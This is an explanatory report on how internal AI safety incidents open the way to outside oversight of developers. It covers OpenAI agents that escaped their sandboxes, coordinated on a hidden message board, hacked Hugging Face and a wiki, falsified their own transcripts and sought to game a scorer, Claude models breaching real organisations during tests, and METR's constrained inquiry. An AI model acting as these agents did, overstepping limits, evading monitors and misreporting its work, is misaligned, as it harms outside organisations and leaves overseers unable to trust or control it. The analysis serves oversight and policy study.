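# How internal AI safety incidents create openings for external oversight of developers

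## Internal incidents, outside oversight and the people involved

An internal incident at an AI company is a safety or security failure in the company's own training, testing or internal use of AI, whether or not it harms anyone outside. External oversight is the examination or direction of such a company by people it does not employ, ranging from a review the company requests to a court order. Outsiders normally see little of what happens inside these companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. An incident can let outsiders see more, either for a few weeks or permanently, but sometimes it changes nothing.

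The companies in question are frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and developers as the firms that train such models or significantly extend them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are examples. California's statute of September 2025, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

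A training run is the process that produces a model. Over weeks or months, computers adjust the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a very large body of data or earn high scores on set tasks. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction between them. An evaluation is a test in which researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Researchers use some evaluations to find out what a system can do and others to look for bad behaviour. They usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems.

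### Why things go wrong before release

An agent in a training run or an evaluation already has tools and takes actions. If the sandbox has a hole, those actions can reach other people's computers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the breach as a reason to settle what outside auditors may see.

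Companies also use new models internally, often for AI research, before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment and describes its governance as apparently absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and experiments. A fault in such a model can therefore do damage inside or outside the company months before a customer could notice.

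METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how serious this risk was in February and March 2026, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents working inside those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, but expected that to change substantially within months.

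The law still only partly covers internal use of AI models. Under the California statute, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to third parties, but not when it keeps the model in-house. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its own risk assessments, normally every three months.

### Who can do what inside the company

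Executives have the widest powers. They can stop a training run, delay a release or sign a contract with an outside reviewer, but they also answer for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. Heads of product and research set schedules and allocate staff and computing power, so they can slow a project without forbidding it. Safety researchers run many of the evaluations and may be the first to know that something is wrong, but they can mostly only inform others and delay work. Where a release needs their approval, they have a weak veto. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deployment date. Security staff hold the logs and can cut a system off in an emergency. Lawyers help decide what leaves the company and when.

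The board of directors usually works through a committee. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is responsible for overseeing safety and security decisions. According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the leading companies' safety policies name the bodies that decide and commit the companies to halt or withhold deployment when the required safeguards are missing. But Mengesha expects firms to resist fixed triggers because such triggers take discretion away from managers.

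The California statute, in AGORA's copy, requires large developers to give staff who handle the most serious risks an anonymous channel for reporting danger. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a director accused in a report does not see it. The same staff may also go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger or a breach of the statute, and the company may not retaliate. The statute's list of recipients does not include journalists or private evaluators.

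An employee who talks to an outside evaluator takes a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and such fear cuts off information whether or not it is justified.

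Any insider can resign, and although doing so ends their access, it can still have large effects. Beth Barnes, by her own description one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, left in 2022 because she thought she would be more effective from outside. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes how she then founded METR.

An internal faction is a group of people inside a company who share aims and have some way to push for them. Factions cut across departments. A security chief and a safety researcher may want the same pause for different reasons, and a product lead may join them if a delay now looks cheaper than a recall later.

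### Who stands outside

An organisation harmed by an incident is unusual in that it has its own records of what happened and needs no one's permission to discuss them, and it can also sue.

Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have technical skill but usually no power of their own. Some now work as embedded assessors, spending a period inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. NPR describes their dealings with the companies as lopsided. Evaluations also have limits, and an overseer who could only run them would miss a lot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test settings.

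Journalists depend on sources and documents, and can publish what others have promised to keep confidential. In October 2026, Reuters obtained a contract between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that such contracts can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Public officials hold the enforceable powers. Regulators receive reports and, where a statute allows, inspect or approve. State attorneys general can sue companies. California's, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and presented the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Legislators can call witnesses and write new laws. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the breach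 on 30 September, according to METR's list of publications. Investors and insurers can apply pressure less publicly, by withholding money or cover until somebody independent has checked a company's claims. Mengesha observes that none of these groups has authority over the whole field, and a response to a serious failure would need several of them at once.

### Invited and compelled access

The company grants invited access by agreement and can narrow or end it. It must give compelled access when a law, permit, subpoena or court order requires it.

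Government bodies, like private evaluators, often test AI systems at the developer's invitation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of this testing, though not a flattering one. It describes how CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, at first thought them useless to an attacker, and then combined them with a further technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

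Oversight that depends on a developer's invitation is limited by the terms of that invitation. In METR's early 2026 exercise, each of the four companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, likewise leaves it to developers to engage assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful.

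Compulsion has a different weakness, because it applies only to what the law specifies. The California statute gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is largely limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face did not meet it. Compelled access also doesn't always go deeper than voluntary access. The state receives the developer's own summary, while METR, as a guest, worked with the companies' most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. At present, an invited outsider may well see more than a state official, but has less recourse if the company withdraws access.

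### Five questions for any arrangement

Words like "independent" and "audit" cover very different things in practice. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. Who chooses the overseer?
2. What can the overseer see without asking permission?
3. What can it publish?
4. What can it order or stop?
5. How long does the arrangement last?

An invented company, Alder, is testing an agent for bookkeeping. The sandbox turns out to have a working internet connection, and the agent copies files from a real accounting firm's server. Alder informs the firm and invites a nonprofit to investigate, choosing it from three it had worked with before. The reviewers may read all logs from the week of the test but must ask for anything else. They may publish their conclusions, but Alder may black out whatever it considers confidential. They can recommend that Alder suspend similar tests, but Alder is free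 to ignore them. Their access ends after thirty days. The reviewers do honest work and establish how the agent got out. They also ask for the previous year's logs to find out whether it had happened before, and Alder refuses. Their report mentions the refusal, and nothing further happens.

If the accounting firm sues, Alder does not get to pick the judge. The court can order Alder to hand over the old logs and can forbid further tests until the sandbox is fit for use, and its order stays in force until a court lifts it. But the lawsuit may make less public than the nonprofit did, because the logs could remain under seal and the parties could settle before anyone outside the case has read them.

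In practice, outside assessors' access also varies between developers. Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 with access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic did choose METR. At OpenAI, assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved, and none of them can read its internal messaging system, according to researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

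What an overseer needs to see is partly an empirical question, and Goyal and colleagues tried to answer it by simulating audits with small neural networks as the auditors. They varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In some cases an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of another, so auditors and developers could bargain over the mix. However, the fairness and manipulation audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the experiments left out logs and documents, on which the inquiry into an incident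 like Alder's would mostly depend.

### From incident to lasting oversight

When an incident leads to lasting oversight, it tends to pass through six stages. Something goes wrong. People outside the company learn of it. The news becomes a scandal, meaning that the public sees a wrong that someone must answer for. Inside the company, the factions that wanted more caution gain influence. Someone outside then uses their power to negotiate a contract, file a lawsuit or pass a law. Finally, the resulting arrangement remains in place after public attention fades. Political scientists have studied the middle of this sequence as "focusing events", which are sudden harms that the public and policymakers learn of together, and "policy windows", which are short periods when a problem, a proposal and political will coincide.

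An incident can fail to lead to outside oversight at any step. A company may keep it secret, or tell only the state, whose incident files are exempt from public records requests under the California statute. The public may not care. Executives may treat the incident as an engineering fault, fix the sandbox and leave the same people in charge. An official who wants to act may find that no statute applies.

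The stages do not always occur in order. In November 2026, California's lawsuit and OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors came within days of each other, so compelled and voluntary oversight were proceeding at the same time. It is unclear how much of either will last. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people who will stay for four months, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

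## The breach of Hugging Face and the investigation that followed

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Its agents worked in separate sandboxes, many of them without internet access or any permitted way to contact one another. But they could install software from a shared internal store, and in May they began leaving notes there for each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first request came on 12 May, from an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach. By 26 May agents had found a way through the store to the open internet.

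### What OpenAI's staff saw

At about that time, an internal team noticed prohibited internet access and an agent using the store as a message board. But OpenAI writes in a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders who handled the next security incident, in early July, did not know that the board existed or what it meant.

By then, other staff had found the board a second time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and recognised that agents were using the store to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and kept using them until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the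 store.

Responders to the collapse found on 5 July that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and on 6 July reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, attributes the failure to the evidence being scattered. A researcher reading a transcript sees odd behaviour in one task, a security tool registers strange network traffic, and whoever runs the store sees an outage. Each problem has a routine fix, and once the store was working again, its repair became a reason to carry on. This explanation fits the dates well, although the 27 June responders had two of the pieces of evidence at once.

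Sources disagree about how much OpenAI is to blame. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) goes further, describing staff who saw the message board several times, including in late May, and decided not to halt work or tell their superiors. OpenAI's account supports a decision to continue only for 27 June. It describes what the team saw in late May, but not what the team decided or whom it told.

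### The attack

When tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board were among those 198. On 8 July, agents that were stuck restored the board by finding new ways to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

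METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research, has the best figures for what followed. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

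On 10 July an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. From 11 to 13 July agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collect internal passwords and keys, and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The attack had slowed by then because a large share of the agents, including every important coordinator, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not find out why, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention that they stopped.

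The agents' conduct was worse than the first accounts suggested. In the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, agents frequently wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined in anyway. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's own post-mortem, had written in late July that they might not even have considered the work cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In one of the small exceptions, an agent vetoed another's plan to email an account's owner because this would be social engineering. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

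They also had little to gain. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The paper that introduced ExploitGym led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer, and they went into Hugging Face's systems largely to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

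### Who told whom

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to discover that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research network, where they gained full control of a cluster of machines. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says that nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had found one of OpenAI's server addresses and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we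 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same sequence of events, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July, nine days after the attack began and nearly eight weeks after the internal team first saw the message board. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but also wrote that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That sentence comes right after a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, so a reader would naturally take it to mean that OpenAI had caught that break-in. The August report supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI detected an attack on its own network and used Hugging Face's evidence to help connect it to the break-in there.

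All of this rests on the companies' own accounts, and what California's lawsuit says about OpenAI's conduct is allegation.

### How the outside inquiry worked

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the analysis and limited the dates they could examine. They agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It valued that use at about $400,000.

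The agreement set seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed publicly for inquiries of this kind, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how OpenAI had handled the incident or how it planned to prevent another.

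The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They could ask for records, and how much they received changed a great deal over three visits:

- **29–31 July.** This was meant to be the only visit, at two days. OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and handed over the full record of the message board (1.2 million entries) late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.
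- **5–6 August.** The investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts it had supplied covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.
- **15–16 August.** OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search that METR could check. The investigators now traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely source.

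The last visit changed the findings as well as the sample size. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of what the agents were trying to achieve had "shifted greatly". The inquiry would have missed much of what people now cite it for if it had ended after two days, as planned.

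On 3 August METR had proposed a much broader set of records, which OpenAI turned down because assembling them would take too long. METR was willing to go ahead with the evidence it had, provided it could state clearly how incomplete that evidence was, so OpenAI did not have to provide more. But the terms allowed METR to describe the scope of its work, and OpenAI faced the prospect of an independent report that openly rested on a minority of the evidence. This was probably part of why OpenAI then found more evidence to provide. Outside investigators who depend on a developer for access have little leverage, but being free to describe the terms of that access gives them some.

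In other respects OpenAI kept control of what METR could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, and they paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that some drafting and editing choices were affected by the investigators' knowledge that an unwelcome report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though the investigators stand by their conclusions.

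Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and three people could not read more than a thousand of them. They handed most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied to it. Even the AI-written summaries were too much to read, and the investigators had little time for the results of three of the twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. METR defends its use of AI by saying that nobody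 could have done the job in the time available without it, which is surely right.

The arrangement looks weak when judged by the five questions. OpenAI chose the overseers, who had six days on site. They could see nothing without asking and could publish little without OpenAI's agreement. They could not order or stop anything, and they could not assess OpenAI's remedies, which were out of scope. OpenAI did behave better than the invented company Alder in one respect, because it handed over more records on request, but only for a period it had set.

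### What each report disclosed

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day that METR and Redwood published theirs. By Fortune's count, OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other was 91. METR had not seen OpenAI's text beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The two reports overlap less than one might expect.

| Subject | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
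| What staff saw before the attack | Signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | The outage in early July and the response to it |
| Number of agents | No figure | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack |
| Purpose of the attack | Finding solutions to the test | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Falsified records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | Falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, all in small trials |
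| Damage at Hugging Face | Servers, credentials and repositories in detail | Little detail of its own |
| Attack on OpenAI's network to 19 July | A full account, including the part played by a model related to Astra, OpenAI's next release | Out of scope |
| Origins in training | Cheating and serious unauthorised messaging both rose during training | Out of scope |

The most serious disagreement is over falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but whether they did is not clear from either report. This matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat relies heavily on other models to monitor what agents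 write and do.

OpenAI's publications differ slightly on the purpose of the attack. Its technical report describes the agents as looking for answers, while its shorter summary of the same day says that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. The summary matches METR's account. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. He is right about the employees, but the complaint about the models is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose summary quotes the agents several times.

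OpenAI also makes some reassuring claims that no outsider has tested through this inquiry. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and controls in its commercial products can make models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Either claim may well be true, but both rest on OpenAI's retrospective tests of its own remedies, and it describes some of the experiments as preliminary.

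### Was the inquiry too small?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but find the result alarming. Three researchers had six days to make sense of a mass of records, and OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake, chose the researchers and decided what they saw. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI's terms on the same grounds. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents, with legislation to compel it if companies won't agree.

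METR's own standard supports the critics. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR had also allowed for narrower inquiries to establish basic facts quickly, which is broadly what it then did. The investigators hardly dispute the critics' other points. Greenblatt called the investigation, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation", and Cotra wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

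The inquiry was useful because it established facts that the public would otherwise not know, or would know only from OpenAI. It revealed how many agents there were, that transcripts had been falsified, that nearly all the agents took part once the attack was under way, and that none tried to warn a human. Even people who study such risks professionally had not expected all this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, describes the incident as a major warning shot, perhaps the last. METR considers the inquiry an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on.

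That defence is sound when applied to the agents, but much weaker when applied to oversight of the company. The facts that reflect worst on OpenAI appear in its own report, above all the advice on 27 June that a test could continue even though responders had found the message board. The outside investigators had no mandate to ask who gave that advice, what those people knew or whether anyone objected. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the records.

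Calling the inquiry too small conflates two separate faults. More people and more weeks would have dealt with the unread search results and the dependence on Sol, but would not have opened up the staff decisions of May and June, which OpenAI had put off limits before the first visit. Singh therefore asks for a remit that covers company decisions, as well as time to verify the evidence. OpenAI probably would not have invited anyone on those terms. In August it was still conducting its own review of how its staff had handled the early signals.

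## How incidents become known outside the company, or stay hidden

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. Most of the incidents that became public over the following months took longer to emerge, and their disclosure depended more on the developer. News of an incident can come from the organisation it harmed, the developer, an employee or reporter, researchers who find traces of it, or a legally required report. Whoever discloses an incident first usually chooses the date and what the first account includes.

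### When the affected party speaks

Hugging Face could speak early because it had noticed the intrusion and had its own logs. When OpenAI made its first statement five days later, part of the story was already public, and OpenAI had to make its account fit what had been published.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three had not noticed. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that none of them had. On either account, at least two organisations learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, so they could not have disclosed them first.

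Even a victim who notices an incident may not understand it. In spring 2026, AI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it to leave messages for one another. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents made backup pages to get around the deletions. The public did not hear of the intrusion until September, when researchers worked out whose agents they probably were.

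Victims may also prefer silence, since news of a break-in can alarm customers. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, which let them decide whether to come forward but also meant that outsiders could not ask them for their accounts of what happened.

### When the company speaks first

A company that discloses its own incident decides when to disclose it and how to describe it. Anthropic's disclosure is probably the best example of self-disclosure working well, even though it came months late.

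Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* dates the earliest break-in to April. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day, informed the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. Anthropic therefore published about a week after discovering the incidents, but evidence of the first break-in had been in its records for around three months, and it looked for that evidence only after a rival had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic conceded that it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts.

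The search covered 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find secret data hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs such tests, had set them up. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two.

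In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's internet domain. In four runs, Opus 4.7 failed to get into the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second case, Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package under a name it had found in a fake onboarding document. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed new packages automatically, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system.

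Anthropic also interpreted what had happened. It found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and wrote that the models had mostly been mistaken about whether their surroundings were real. That may well be right, but Help Net Security also quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after concluding that the environment was probably real. Readers could compare the two statements only because Anthropic had disclosed both.

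Disclosure by one company can prompt disclosure by others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement and urges other AI labs to conduct similar reviews. Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August. A first disclosure is therefore valuable beyond the incident it reports, because it gives every other developer a reason to search old records and makes it riskier to stay silent about any incident in them.

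Companies sometimes volunteer incidents that nobody was about to expose. In July OpenAI described an internal model that had misbehaved badly enough for staff to take it offline while they built new safeguards. The commentator thezvi calls the disclosure remarkably candid in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. But OpenAI did not share it from its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion. Reporting a model's dangerous behaviour also advertises how capable the model is, which gives sceptics a reason to discount even an honest report.

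### Employees, reporters and outside researchers

When an employee takes an incident to a reporter, the reporter decides when to publish and whom to believe, and the company is left to confirm, deny or decline to comment. Google did not confirm an incident from May until September, after a press report.

Outside researchers can sometimes discover incidents without a source inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the agents on DseWiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. Their findings appeared on 4 September together with a Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework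 within weeks* gives a figure of roughly 18,000 posts.

Nothing on the site proved who owned the agents, so the researchers inferred it from indirect evidence. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The messages included advice on cheating in tasks, bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what the agents were doing.

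This evidence could show what the agents had done, but the staff visits only hinted that OpenAI knew. Two people inside the company told Reuters that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into such behaviour, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false. The public learned of the incident and of OpenAI's silence about it on the same day, which did more damage than either disclosure would have done alone.

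Reuters and the researchers had refused OpenAI's request to see the findings before publication, so OpenAI was, unusually, commenting on someone else's account. It confirmed the episode the next day. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer when asked why it had not discussed the episode publicly before the Reuters story.

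According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later gave as its reason that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web considers the distinction real, since the Hugging Face breach affected another organisation's security while the wiki activity looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the choice of category had large effects. The Hugging Face breach went through a standard security response, in which the company contacts whoever was harmed. OpenAI filed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended, and at the time it had no fixed practice for disclosing that. It is also hard to see why the wiki's moderator, who spent part of the summer deleting the agents' pages, did not count as an outsider with an interest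 in the matter.

The wiki was not an isolated case. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. But independent searching works only when agents leave traces on the open internet. It would not have found an incident confined to a developer's own network, such as the takeover of the cluster at OpenAI in July.

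### How long the public waited

The table compares the delays. In the third column, "by" means the company knew no later than that date. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Victims on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
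| Meta | Months before disclosure | By 5 August | 5 August |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September |
| Google | May | By September | September, after a press report |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI, files shared between agents | April | By 16 September | 16 September |
| OpenAI, file uploaded to fake a citation | October 2025 | By 16 September | 16 September |

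The Hugging Face breach became public within days. It is the only case in the table in which a victim with its own records disclosed the incident first. The other cases took roughly three months or more to become public. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* likewise describes Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as reporting incidents months after they happened.

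A long delay can mean that the company didn't know about the incident, or that it knew and said nothing. Anthropic didn't know for most of its three months, a problem that calls for better monitoring. OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks and said nothing, which better monitoring would not have changed. The table can separate these cases only where someone has established when the company knew, and often only the company can say. Even then, the date may be arguable. Only one team at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board in May, so whether OpenAI knew about it then depends on whose knowledge counts.

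Automated monitoring alone will not catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in commercial services with paying customers, whereas an internal test has no customers to complain.

The Medicare case shows how much it can matter who is affected. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so OpenAI's agents had entered the portal of an organisation that answered to a government. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, less than four weeks after the government learned of the entry. A volunteer moderator of a German wiki has no comparable forum.

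### Two incidents that stayed inside for more than a year

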